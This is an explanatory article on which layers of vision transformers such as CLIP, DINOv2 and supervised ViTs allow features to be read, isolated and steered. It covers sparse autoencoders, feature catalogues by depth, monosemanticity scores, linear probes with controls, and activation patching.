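# Which layers of vision transformers support feature disentanglement and steerability

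## Layers, features and interventions

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors together through a stack of similarly built layers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design as an image classifier, and it has since become a building block of larger systems that combine images with text. Researchers can pause such a model between two layers, change some of the numbers, and let the computation run on to the output. This sometimes changes many properties of the result at once and sometimes little beyond a single property, such as whether the model treats a face as blond. The outcome depends partly on the layer, and researchers disagree about which layer is best. A fair part of that disagreement arises because they use the same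 name for different measurements.

### One image through twelve blocks

The base-size model has 12 layers, also called blocks, and 86 million parameters. It divides a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch is 16 by 16 pixels, so it holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector of width 768 (the two numbers are equal by coincidence), and the model adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The resulting vectors are called patch tokens. The model places one extra vector, the CLS token (short for "class"), in front of them. This token has the same starting value for every image and doesn't represent any particular patch.

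Dosovitskiy and colleagues write the rest of the computation in three lines, where $z_\ell$ is the whole set of token vectors after block $\ell$ and $L$ is the number of blocks:

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}$$

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

$$y = \mathrm{LN}(z_L^0)$$

MSA is multi-head self-attention. For each token, each of its 12 parallel "heads" computes weights over all the tokens and returns a weighted mixture of information from them. MLP is a small feed-forward network that widens each vector from 768 to 3,072 numbers, applies a non-linear function, and narrows the result back to 768. It works on each token separately, so only attention moves information between parts of the image. LN, layer normalisation, rescales a token's vector to a standard size before each step. The superscript 0 in the last line refers to the CLS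 token, whose vector alone is used to compute the output $y$.

The plus signs matter most for interventions because each block adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it. The running sum is called the residual stream, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes it as a "communication channel" between the parts of the network. After 12 blocks, the CLS token equals its starting value plus 24 additions, 12 from attention and 12 from feed-forward networks. If a researcher adds a vector to the CLS token after block 5, that vector remains in the final sum unless a later block cancels it. Blocks 6 to 12 also compute on an altered input, so their additions change. An edit after block 12 changes the sum only directly, since no later blocks compute on it.

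In the last equation, the output depends on the CLS token alone, so changing the patch tokens after block 12 does not affect it. Changing them after block 11 can affect the output only through the attention step of block 12. Researchers who edit "layer 11" or "the last layer" therefore have to specify which tokens they edited.

### Training, and how CLIP classifies

The same stack of blocks can be trained in quite different ways. In supervised training, the model learns to predict each image's category label. In CLIP's contrastive training, it learns to match each image with its own caption among the captions of many other images. DINO-type training, which *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes as self-distillation, uses neither labels nor captions. Instead, the model learns to reproduce targets that another version of itself generates.

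Many steering experiments use CLIP. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP's two networks together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One network turns an image into a vector, called its embedding, and the other does the same for a text. Each training batch held $N = 32{,}768$ pairs, which gives $N^2$ possible pairings, of which $N$ are real. Training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors) of the real pairs and lowers it for the other $N^2 - N$. When the image network is a vision transformer, a final linear map projects the CLS token from the last block into the embedding space shared by images and texts.

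This gives a classifier without any training on the task, which is why people call it zero-shot. The user puts each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" and computes the text embeddings once. For an image $I$ and class texts $t_c$, the probability of class $c$ is

$$p(c \mid I) = \frac{\exp\big(k \cos(I, t_c)\big)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\big(k \cos(I, t_{c'})\big)}$$

with a scale $k$ that the model learned in training. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard set of labelled photographs, in this way.

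Radford and colleagues capped the scale at 100, and at that value the probabilities are very sensitive to small changes in cosine similarity. If two classes have cosines of 0.25 and 0.23 to the image, the difference of 0.02 becomes 2 in the exponent, which gives probabilities of about 88% and 12%. An edit that lowers the first cosine by 0.04 and leaves the second alone reverses them. A small movement of the embedding can therefore look like a large success, while a larger movement that crosses no decision boundary leaves the accuracy unchanged. The probabilities also depend on which candidate classes the experimenter supplies, because they must sum to one over those classes.

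### Features as directions

For steering, a feature is a direction in activation space, given by a unit vector $n$ of 768 numbers that represents some property of the image. The dot product of a token's vector with $n$ measures how far the token lies along that direction. The basic steering method is to add a multiple of $n$ to the token's vector or subtract one from it.

Single neurons, which in the residual stream are its 768 coordinates, are usually polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Changing one neuron is therefore usually not a clean way to change one property. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) selected neurons for blond hair, for land or water backgrounds and for written text, and found that the images that most strongly activated them were mixtures of unrelated content. The usual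 explanation, which Joseph and colleagues also give in the toolkit paper, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more at nearly right angles (the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.04). If a model uses many of these directions, each coordinate carries a small share of many features.

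A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to recover the directions. It is a separate network, which researchers train on the activations of a finished model, and it rewrites an activation $x$ as

$$x = \sum_j f_j(x)\, n_j + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $n_j$ is the unit-length direction of feature $j$, $f_j(x)$ is the strength of that feature in this activation, $b$ is a constant bias vector, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error, the part the sum does not reproduce. The SAEs of Joseph and colleagues have 49,152 directions in a 768-dimensional space, or 64 per dimension. Training reduces the error while keeping most strengths at zero. One version penalizes the total size of the strengths, and another, called TopK, keeps only the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. Training does not specify which properties the features should represent, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature stands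 for, usually by looking at the images that activate it most.

To steer feature $j$ to a chosen strength $s$, one replaces $x$ with $x + (s - f_j(x))\,n_j$. Ablating the feature means setting $s$ to zero. This edit keeps the error term $\epsilon(x)$. Feeding the model only the edited sum changes the feature's strength and also removes the error term.

The second change isn't always small, and it varies with depth. Joseph and colleagues' toolkit includes penalty-trained SAEs for the CLS token of a CLIP model with 32-pixel patches. These reproduce 96% of the variance of the activations after block 3 but only 65% after block 12, though part of the fall may come from tuning, since the penalty differs from layer to layer. Putting the block-12 reconstruction into the model without steering raised its loss slightly, while the TopK version lowered it slightly. A fair test of steering therefore compares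 the edited reconstruction with the unedited one, and comparisons between layers should allow for how well each layer's SAE fits.

### Disentanglement under intervention

Disentanglement is the degree to which one property can change without changing others. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how it fails. Let $n_b$ be a unit vector for "blond" and $n_m$ a unit vector for "male", and suppose their cosine is 0.3. A researcher adds 10 units of blond:

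$$x' = x + 10\,n_b$$

The reading along the blond direction goes up by 10. The reading along the male direction goes up by

$$10\,(n_b \cdot n_m) = 10 \times 0.3 = 3$$

although the researcher never touched it. With a cosine of −0.3 it would have gone down by 3. With a cosine of 0.04, about what chance would give, the side effect would be 0.4.

If both directions are known, a researcher can correct for the overlap by subtracting it and moving along $n_b - 0.3\,n_m$. Ten units of this leave the male reading unchanged and raise the blond reading by 10 × (1 − 0.09) = 9.1, so the full effect takes about 11 units. This protects only the property the researcher thought of. The other directions in the dictionary keep their overlaps, and with a few hundred features active in a typical CLIP patch token, small overlaps can add up.

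SAE strengths can hide the problem. In the equation above, raising $f_b$ by 10 changes the summed vector's dot product with the male direction by 3, even though $f_m$ stays the same. The edit looks clean in the SAE strengths, but the later blocks receive only the summed vector, not each feature's separate contribution.

The angle between two features also doesn't determine whether they are disentangled. Whether those 3 units affect the output depends on what the later blocks compute from them, which may be nothing. Two features at exact right angles can still interfere, because a feed-forward network a few blocks later can combine them non-linearly. Testing disentanglement therefore requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on both the intended property and the others, at the output or another stated point.

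### Four meanings of a good layer

A layer can be good for a property in at least four ways, and a layer that is good in one way may be bad in another.

The weakest claim is that the property is *readable* there. A researcher freezes the model, collects activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier (a linear probe) to predict the property from them. High accuracy shows that the information is present in a simple form, but not that the model uses it. The patch tokens after block 12 are the clearest example, because a probe may well find hair colour in them, but no edit to them can change the output. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to intervene, for example with activation patching, which copies activations from one image's run into another's.

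A property can also be open to *strong* change, meaning that the output moves far when someone changes the feature. Joseph and colleagues built their steerability score to measure this, using the shifts in CLIP's probabilities over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. A strong effect may not be the intended one. In the two-direction example, adding 100 units of blond moves the blond reading a great deal, but it also moves the male reading by 30.

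A change is *selective* if its intended effect is large compared with its effect on everything else. In the example this ratio is 10 to 3 for an edit of any size, at least within the edited layer. An edit that does almost nothing also harms almost nothing, so selectivity is only informative when the edit is reasonably strong. Many experiments measure selectivity indirectly. Joseph and colleagues, for instance, delete features for blond hair and check whether CLIP gets better at classifying gender, particularly in the subgroup of faces where it does worst (worst-group accuracy). This is close to what a user would want from selective control, though it tests only the side effects that the labels cover.

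Finally, a change can be *lasting*, meaning that it survives the later layers. Blocks after the edit may cancel it, dilute it or turn it into something else, and an edit in block 2 must pass through ten more blocks, compared with one for an edit in block 11. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* measures this directly by removing selected features at one layer and recording how much the activations of selected features at later layers fall. For features that the paper's full method identified as important to a prediction, this score was about 54% in each of three models (one supervised, one CLIP and one DINOv2, a successor of DINO), against 31% to 36% for randomly chosen features. The score is good evidence that changes carry forward, but it can't be used to rank the layers because it averages over all pairs of earlier and later layers.

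Late layers have an advantage in producing lasting change because little computation remains to undo it. This argument doesn't apply to selective change, which depends on how far the property has become mixed with others by that point. The best layer for steering therefore depends on which of the four criteria is used.

### Counting layers

There are two common ways to number the layers of a 12-block model, and confusing them can shift a result by a whole block.

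In the equations of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, $z_0$ is the embedding before any block has run, and $z_8$ is the stream after eight blocks. The widely used software library documented in Hugging Face's *Vision Transformer (ViT)* numbers its list of hidden states the same way, with the embedding output at entry 0 and the stream after eight blocks at entry 8.

Interpretability software tends to number the blocks from 0. In TransformerLens, a popular toolkit for language models, "blocks.7.hook_resid_post" is the residual stream after block 7, which is the eighth block (*TransformerBridge Model Structure*). The Prisma toolkit keeps these names for vision models. Joseph and colleagues number their layers 0 to 11 and use the label "resid_post" in their tables, so their "layer 7" should mean the residual stream after eight blocks.

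| Blocks completed | Index if 0 is the embedding | Index if 0 is the first block | Part of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | before the first block |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | early |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | early |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | middle |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | middle |
| 9 | 9 | 8 | late |
| 12 | 12 | 11 | late |

With early, middle and late defined as blocks 1 to 4, 5 to 8 and 9 to 12, "layer 8" is the last middle block if layers are numbered from one, but the first late block if they are numbered from zero. Stating the number of completed blocks is less ambiguous.

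*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* numbers its layers from L0 and reports 200 features per layer in each of three models, about 6,600 in all. That implies eleven layers per model, but a base-size model has twelve blocks, so the paper's layer labels are best treated as accurate to within one block.

Interventions can also target different points within a block. TransformerLens has separate names for the residual stream before a block, between its attention and feed-forward steps, and after it, and for the feed-forward network's output. Deleting a feature from the feed-forward output removes only what that network would add to the stream, so the feature remains if earlier blocks have already added it.

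## What features are found at each depth

Researchers can list the features in each layer before changing anything inside a model, as *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* does for supervised, CLIP and DINOv2 models. The researchers trained a TopK SAE on the residual stream at each layer, using ImageNet photographs and all token types. They tried several dictionary sizes and limits on the number of active features, then kept a version for each layer that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained. As a result, the dictionaries differ in size between layers.

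They then labelled 200 features per layer by hand, looking at the images that activated each feature most, those images' classes, and the individual patches where the feature fired. The patches matter most in early layers, where a feature may fire on a single patch and the rest of the image is irrelevant. They assigned each feature to one of eleven categories. Eight describe content: line, shape, colour, texture, object, background, position in the image, and "semantic", for concepts that are hard to name in a word. The other three are for features with a consistent pattern that fits no other category, features with several unrelated meanings, and features in which the labellers could see no pattern.

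### From colours and lines to objects

Features for colours and lines are common in the early layers, and features for objects become more prominent in the later ones. One feature in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner lines up with the patch grid and isn't split across several patches. The second layer contains curve detectors, each of which fires for curves at a particular angle, and together they cover all angles. In L5, a single feature responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

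Position features fire at a fixed place whatever the image shows. In early layers, that place is often a single row, column or patch. The regions become blurred in deeper layers, probably because attention has mixed information between patches.

The researchers also traced single images through the supervised model. At each layer, they picked the few features with the largest estimated effect on the predicted class. The table gives three of these traces, with the paper's layer labels.

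| Layers | Granny Smith apple | Street sign | Tabby cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0–L2 | green colour | stripes, diagonal lines, curves | fur texture, whiskers |
| L3–L5 | green colour | letters and numerals | whiskers |
| L6–L8 | round shape, then round fruit | wide board | whiskers, eyes |
| L9–L10 | Granny Smith apples | signboard, signal lights | face, stripes, then tabby cat |

Steering "the writing on the sign" means changing different features at different depths. At L0 the writing is a stripe pattern, and a stripe feature presumably also responds to fences and zebras, so weakening it to remove text would probably affect those too. From L3 there are features for characters. At L9 one feature combines the apple's colour and shape, so changing it would not turn the apple red while keeping it an apple. Properties like these may be easiest to change after the model has formed a feature for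 them and before it has merged that feature into a larger one, though a catalogue can't test this.

Feature directions also shift from layer to layer. In the apple trace, the next-layer feature with the most similar direction was always among the important ones, so a good deal carries over through the residual stream. But one L4 feature seems to combine two L3 features. Its cosine similarity is 0.44 and 0.48 with the two individually and 0.62 with their combined vector. The best single match at L3 reaches only 0.68, so a steering vector taken from one layer may fit the next imperfectly.

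In a separate test, the researchers and 16 people without a background in the field rated whether 640 examples per layer were interpretable, without knowing which were SAE features and which were single neurons. Both groups rated the features well above the neurons at every layer. Ratings were generally higher in the early and late layers than in the middle ones, where features often represent things like the narrow space between two objects or a vanishing point. A feature can be consistent but hard to name, so the lower ratings don't show that the middle layers are more entangled.

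The three models are surprisingly similar, given how differently they were trained. Their proportions of each category follow similar patterns across depth, and in all three, images of the same class share more of their important features in later layers. However, the eleven categories are broad enough that they could hide differences between the models. For instance, if CLIP had many more features for written words than DINOv2, most of them could still be classified as "object" or "semantic".

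### How many features are active at once

Joseph and colleagues found that 300 to 700 features of their penalty-trained SAEs are active in a typical patch token of a CLIP model with 32-pixel patches. Patches near the centre of the image have more active features than those at the edges, and this remains true up to the last layer.

The CLS token has few active features in the early layers and many more around layers 6 to 7, which is after seven or eight blocks. This fits its role of collecting information from the patches. The SAEs for the feed-forward outputs show the start of this rise, from about 3 active CLS features in the first block to 31 in the sixth at one fixed sparsity penalty, with a small dip in between. The early CLS token therefore contains little image content to edit, and someone who wants to change hair colour at that depth would probably have to edit the patches.

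Joseph and colleagues also compared CLIP with GPT-2, a language model whose tokens have 20 to 50 active features on average. They report that CLIP's patch tokens have 3 to 14 times as many, although their two ranges imply a factor of 6 to 35. The gap is large either way, but some of it may come from differences between the SAEs. The GPT-2 figures come from SAEs that others had trained and released, and the count depends heavily on the sparsity penalty. For the feed-forward output of CLIP's first block, a penalty ten times weaker raised the average from 57 active features to 598, while the explained variance rose only from 89% to 99%. The contrast between patch tokens and the CLS token is more reliable, because both counts come from the same SAE.

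### How well the dictionaries fit

A poor dictionary can make a layer look entangled even when the model represents the properties separately. Suppose an SAE can use only 64 features for a patch token that contains several hundred. It can stay within that limit by merging features that often occur together, such as ducks and water, but deleting the merged feature then affects both. The SAE may also leave part of a property in its error term, which steering doesn't change, so the layer will seem hard to steer.

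Joseph and colleagues' TopK SAEs with 64 active features fit some layers better than others. They explain 83% of the variance at layer 1, 68% at layer 2, 70% at layer 3, 80% at layer 4 and 69% at layer 5. From layer 6 to layer 11 they explain between 78% and 83%, with 83% at layer 9. Any comparison that uses these SAEs therefore puts layers 2, 3 and 5 at a disadvantage.

CLIP's loss with the reconstruction in place can't help to rank the layers by how much the missing variance matters to the model. The paper lists a loss of 6.762 at every layer, exactly the same as without the SAE. Replacing the activations with zeros raises it only to 6.908, the loss from guessing evenly among 1,000 classes (the natural logarithm of 1,000), so the measure has almost no room to show damage.

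Other studies find that different layers are the hardest to reconstruct. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, deeper layers generally need larger or less sparse dictionaries to reach the same fit, except for the last two, which need fewer features. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) used a cross-layer transcoder instead of an SAE. It extracts sparse features from the input to each block's feed-forward network and uses them to reproduce the outputs of that network and the feed-forward networks in later blocks. For CLIP with 32-pixel patches, tested on small photographs from CIFAR-100, their best version explained at least 96% of the variance at layers 0 and 11 but only about 86% around layers 7 to 9.

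Layer 9 is among the best-fitted layers in one study and among the worst in another, so a bad fit is weak evidence that the layer itself is unusually complicated. These results don't directly contradict each other, because a feed-forward output is only one addition to the residual stream, and the studies also used different images, patch sizes and dictionary sizes.

### Scoring features for a single meaning

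Hand labelling is slow and partly subjective. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed an automatic score for monosemanticity, the degree to which a feature responds to one thing only. The idea is that the images which activate such a feature should resemble each other. A separate image model, DINOv2 in the main experiments, turns each image into an embedding, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between images $n$ and $m$. If $a_n$ is the feature's activation on image $n$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the score is a weighted average of the similarities:

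$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

The preprint describes the score as a weighted average, but its formula divides by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight. With that formula, a feature that fires on few images could never score near 1, so the paper's high scores only make sense as weighted averages.

Suppose a feature fires on two parrots, with activations 1 and 0.8, and on a ruler, with activation 0.5. The parrots have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the ruler. The three pairs have weights 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, so the score is (0.72 + 0.05 + 0.04) / 1.7, or about 0.48. If the ruler's activation falls to 0.1, the score rises to about 0.75.

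To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues asked people 1,000 questions about which of two sets of images was more uniform. The majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 93.5% when the two sets' scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, and 55.7%, little better than chance, when they differed by less than 0.1.

To compare layers, they trained SAEs on the CLS token of a large CLIP model with 24 blocks. The results are the scores of the single best feature at each point, here for one of the two SAE types they tested:

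| Where the SAE was trained | Same width as the layer | 16 times as wide | 64 times as wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Layer 17 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Layer 22 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Layer 23 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Output of the final projection | 0.57 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The best ordinary neuron scores 0.01 at every point. Depth affects the scores much less than dictionary width does, and at the largest width it has no effect. This is partly because these are maximum scores. A feature that fires on only two nearly identical photographs scores close to 1, and a very wide dictionary is likely to contain one. The average feature could vary a good deal with depth without changing these scores.

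The comparison also starts at layer 11 of 24, so it leaves out the early layers, where the score would be hardest to trust. For example, a detector for curves at one angle may respond to teapots, snakes and road bends. An image model that sorts pictures by subject would rate those pictures as dissimilar, so the detector would get a low score even though it consistently responds to the same kind of curve.

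*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) raises a related problem, that the score depends on the image model used to compute it. CLIP's embeddings all point in roughly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.52 between two images, compared with 0.07 for a DINOv3 model. Computing the score with CLIP raises it for all features, including incoherent ones. Pach and colleagues' main results avoid most of this problem because they use the same DINOv2 model to compute the score at every layer.

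Filus and Pokuciński's alternative needs no outside model. It measures whether images that activate the same feature also share other active features, by dividing the number of features active in both images by the number active in either. For SAEs trained on DINOv3, the two scores mostly agree, with rank correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 configurations. They agree less for CLIP. The new score could in principle compare early and late layers more fairly, but the experiments cover only one set of image embeddings per model.

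### Whether a feature belongs to one layer

A catalogue assigns each feature to the layer where someone found it, but the residual stream carries features forward, so the same feature can turn up at several depths. Chatzoudis and colleagues used their transcoders to ask where the content of each layer comes from. The transcoder writes the feed-forward output at layer $j$ as a sum of contributions $c_{i \to j}$, one from each layer $i$ up to and including $j$. If $\hat y_j$ is the sum, the share of layer $i$ is

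$$\frac{\langle c_{i \to j},\, \hat y_j \rangle}{\lVert \hat y_j \rVert^2}$$

and the shares add up to 1. A negative share means that the layer's contribution partly cancels the rest.

For patch tokens, most of the total comes from features of the same layer, while for the CLS token the contributions are spread unevenly over many layers. Keeping the four largest of the twelve contributions to the final layer recovered CLIP's original accuracy, and removing only the largest lowered it substantially. Several layers can therefore matter for a single output, and a layer can be a poor place to change a property simply because other layers supply the same information. The method covers only the feed-forward networks, so it attributes nothing to the attention steps.

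The layer where a feature is easiest to detect can also change during training. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) call this migration in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*. They trained SAEs on the CLS token at every layer of a 12-block model, at many points during training. To follow a feature, they ranked images by how strongly each image activated it and looked for a similar ranking at other layers and times. They computed the correlation between rankings in two ways, by applying the original SAE to the new activations and by searching the new SAE for the best match, and used the higher value.

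Features migrated between layers mostly early in training, and more often toward earlier layers than deeper ones. Features in the deeper layers settled sooner and more firmly. Training set size did not affect most of the measures. A map of features from a barely trained model may be out of date by the end of training, especially in the shallow layers. One weakness of the method is that the best match among many candidates will show some correlation by chance. Järve and colleagues discard weak matches, but their cut-off is half of each feature's second-highest similarity score, so a feature with no real counterpart elsewhere also gets a low cut-off. They treat the SAE features only as candidates and don't assume that each one is meaningful to people.

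### Interpretable features and used features

Most of these labels are based on where a feature fires, which can differ from what makes it fire. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced SAE feature activations back to the input patches that caused them, at each layer of a large CLIP model. A feature they call "Despair" fires most strongly on a piece of background floor, but a combination of spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the picture causes it to fire. To check their method, they added patches to a blank image one at a time. The feature's activation recovered faster when they started with the patches identified as causes than with those where the feature fired most.

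Han and colleagues checked the first 100 features of each layer by hand. They found few such mismatches before layer 9, but about 14% of the features at layer 22 had one. Labels based on the most active patches are therefore least reliable in the late layers, where the catalogue lists the most objects and the most abstract concepts.

A correct label describes what activates a feature but, like a successful probe, doesn't show that the model uses the feature. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* partially tests this by keeping a selected set of features at their normal strength and holding the rest at their median values. Averaged over sets of different sizes, the features with the largest estimated effects recovered 94% of the class score in the supervised model, 85% in DINOv2 and 82% in CLIP. Randomly chosen features recovered 27% to 30%. Part of that gap is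 expected, because most features are inactive on any given image and a random set will include many that contribute nothing.

Joseph and colleagues' steering experiments test more directly whether CLIP uses its features. Of 12,000 features they sampled at layer 11, 1,322 passed their threshold for steerability when turned up to full strength. The rest may need to act with other features, may represent things that the 5,000-word vocabulary doesn't name, or may have no real influence on CLIP's output.

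## Reading a property versus changing it: probes and activation patching

A feature catalogue depends on what people notice in a set of images, whereas probing starts with a property that has known labels, such as the distance to a surface. A researcher measures how well a simple predictor can recover that property from the activations at each layer. Activation patching measures how far the output moves when someone replaces the activations at a layer. Two studies of 12-block vision transformers, one on the layout of scenes and one on counting, show why it is risky to steer at the layer where a probe recovers a property best.

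### Linear probes and their controls

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes for neural networks in general. For each layer separately, the researcher fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ to the frozen activations $h$ so that the prediction

$$\hat y = w \cdot h + b$$

comes as close as possible to the label. For a yes-or-no property, a further function turns this sum into a probability. The researcher then measures the error on images that played no part in the fitting, and plotting it for every layer gives a probe curve.

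In the 2016 experiments, the classes became steadily easier to separate with depth. This is expected for labels that a model was trained to predict, because its last layer has to separate them. How easy other properties are to separate can vary with depth in a very different way.

A good probe score doesn't prove that the model learned anything about the property. In the survey *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) points out that probes can recover a lot of information even from random features. The usual check is to repeat the procedure, with the same images, on a copy of the network with random weights. Whatever a probe recovers from the copy must come from the pixels, the patch positions or the architecture, so the difference between the two scores shows what training added.

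*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) tests the probe rather than the model. The researcher also trains the probe on arbitrary labels, which it can learn only by memorizing them, and subtracts its accuracy on this control task from its accuracy on the real one. The probing literature calls the difference "selectivity", which is unrelated to the selectivity of an intervention.

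Neither check rules out that the probe relies on a simpler cue in the image. Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, tested this with rendered scenes of two spheres, using probes to read the camera's viewing direction from eight frozen vision models. On the camera paths used for fitting, the probes' average errors were between 2° and 7°. A small network given only measurements of the spheres' outlines and shadows did just as well, with an error of 3.6°. But at camera positions far from those paths, the small network's error rose to 63°, while the probes on seven of the eight models stayed between 6° and 9°.

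### Activation patching

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation among the other names for activation patching. The "patching" in the name does not refer to image patches.

Activation patching uses two images, a source and a target, that differ in the property of interest. The researcher runs the model on the source image and saves the activations. They then run the target image up to a chosen layer, replace one or more of its token vectors with the saved ones from the same layer, and run the remaining blocks. If the output moves toward the source image's output, the activations replaced at that layer affect the prediction.

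Researchers often measure the movement by the change in the difference between two logits, the raw class scores before the model turns them into probabilities. Suppose the logit for "two objects" minus the logit for "one object" is 4 for the source image and −3 for the target. If patching raises the target's difference to 2.5, it has covered 5.5 of the 7 units between the two images, or 79%. The prediction has also changed from one object to two, but as with CLIP's accuracy, this change alone doesn't show how large the movement was.

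*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and the way the second input is made can change the conclusions drawn about the same model. Its experiments covered only language models, but vision studies face the same choices.

### Boundaries and depth in a supervised model

In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) probed a base-size model with 16-pixel patches, trained only to classify images into about 21,000 categories. Layer 0 in this study is the embedding, so the layer number equals the number of completed blocks. Sanghavi applied the probes to individual patch tokens and never to the CLS token.

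One set of probes predicted whether a patch contains part of an outline that most human annotators had drawn, using 200 training photographs from BSDS500. The other set predicted a patch's average distance from the camera, using 675 indoor photographs from NYU Depth V2. Sanghavi divided the distances by 10 metres, so an error of 0.1 equals one metre.

The score for boundaries is average precision, which is high when the probe ranks patches that contain a boundary above those that don't. Random guessing would score about 0.34, the share of boundary patches in the test set. For depth, the score is the mean absolute error, so lower is better.

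| Layer | Boundary precision, trained | Boundary precision, random weights | Depth error, trained | Depth error, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.456 | 0.392 | 0.1127 | 0.1195 |
| 3 | 0.817 | 0.597 | 0.1076 | – |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 0.0875 | 0.1111 |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.599 | 0.0878 | 0.1094 |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 0.0875 | 0.1122 |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.0992 | 0.1091 |

Sanghavi mainly concludes that boundaries peak at layers 5 to 6 and depth two or three layers later, at layer 8. The results support that order, but boundaries may become readable only a block or two earlier. Layers 5 and 8 have the same depth error to four decimal places, and layer 6 is only 3 millimetres worse, so depth accuracy plateaus rather than peaking at layer 8. How quickly each measure improves is more informative than where it peaks. Boundary precision makes 96% of its total gain in the first three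 blocks, while depth error makes only a fifth of its improvement. Most of the remaining depth improvement comes in the fourth block, which lowers the error to 0.0887.

In the random-weight control, boundary precision also rises over the first three blocks, from 0.392 to 0.597, which is more than half of the trained model's gain over the same blocks. Attention with random weights still mixes information between patches, and that alone probably makes edges easier to detect. After block 12, the trained model is barely better than the random one for boundaries, but it keeps a small lead for depth.

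Sanghavi also tried non-linear probes with about 257 times as many parameters. They did no better at their best layers (0.826 for boundaries and 0.0920 for depth), so a linear probe seems to capture most of the available information, but the non-linear probes may have overfitted because there were so few training images.

The depth at which a probe is most accurate can differ between models trained in different ways. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, probed whether two patches belong to the same object. This is a property of a pair, so their best probe multiplies coordinates of the two tokens instead of taking a weighted sum. Its accuracy peaked 39% of the way through a large supervised model, 65% through a CLIP model and 78% through a DINOv2 model. In a model trained to fill in hidden patches, it peaked 13%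 of the way through, but at only 76.3% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different objects".

Even within one model, the layer that appears to represent viewing direction best also depends on the form of the probe. Besides ordinary probes, Ding fitted a stricter one that tests whether viewing direction lies in a single two-dimensional plane shared by all scenes. In a 24-block CLIP model, the shared plane was strongest at block 6, while the ordinary probe did best at block 15. In DINOv2, the shared plane was strongest at block 22, later than the ordinary probe's best block, 16.

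### Removing the direction that a probe reads

A linear probe provides a direction as well as a score. If $\hat w$ is the probe's weight vector rescaled to length 1, Sanghavi removes the depth direction from each patch token with the projection

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$$

This leaves everything at right angles to $\hat w$ unchanged. The depth probe's error then rises by 49% to 165% across layers. At the layers with published figures, the rise is 153% at layer 0, 162% at layer 5, 49% at layer 6, 83% at layer 8 and 135% at layer 12. For comparison, Sanghavi reports that removing ten random directions changes the error by less than 1%, although the listed errors imply changes of about 9% at layer 0 and 1.6% at layer 6.

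Sanghavi concludes that depth is concentrated in a single direction, but the experiment can't show this. If we put the edited vector into the probe, the part that depends on the image cancels:

$$w \cdot h' + b = w \cdot h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,(w \cdot \hat w) + b = b$$

With $w$ removed, the probe predicts the same constant $b$ for every patch of every image. The error after removal therefore measures how badly $b$ fits the distances, which depends partly on the value $b$ took during fitting. This makes the smaller rise in error at layer 6 weak evidence for Sanghavi's suggestion that depth is spread over more directions there. A random direction is nearly at right angles to $w$, so removing it has to leave the prediction almost unchanged. Sanghavi acknowledges part of this problem, noting that the experiment shows that the direction matters to the probe, not that the model uses depth for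 classification.

A better test is to fit a new probe after the removal. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) does this for small sequence models and uses a two-coordinate example to explain the problem. Suppose a layer stores a value $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that direction leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails completely, but a new one can recover $y$ exactly from the second copy. In Jiang's experiments, the new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

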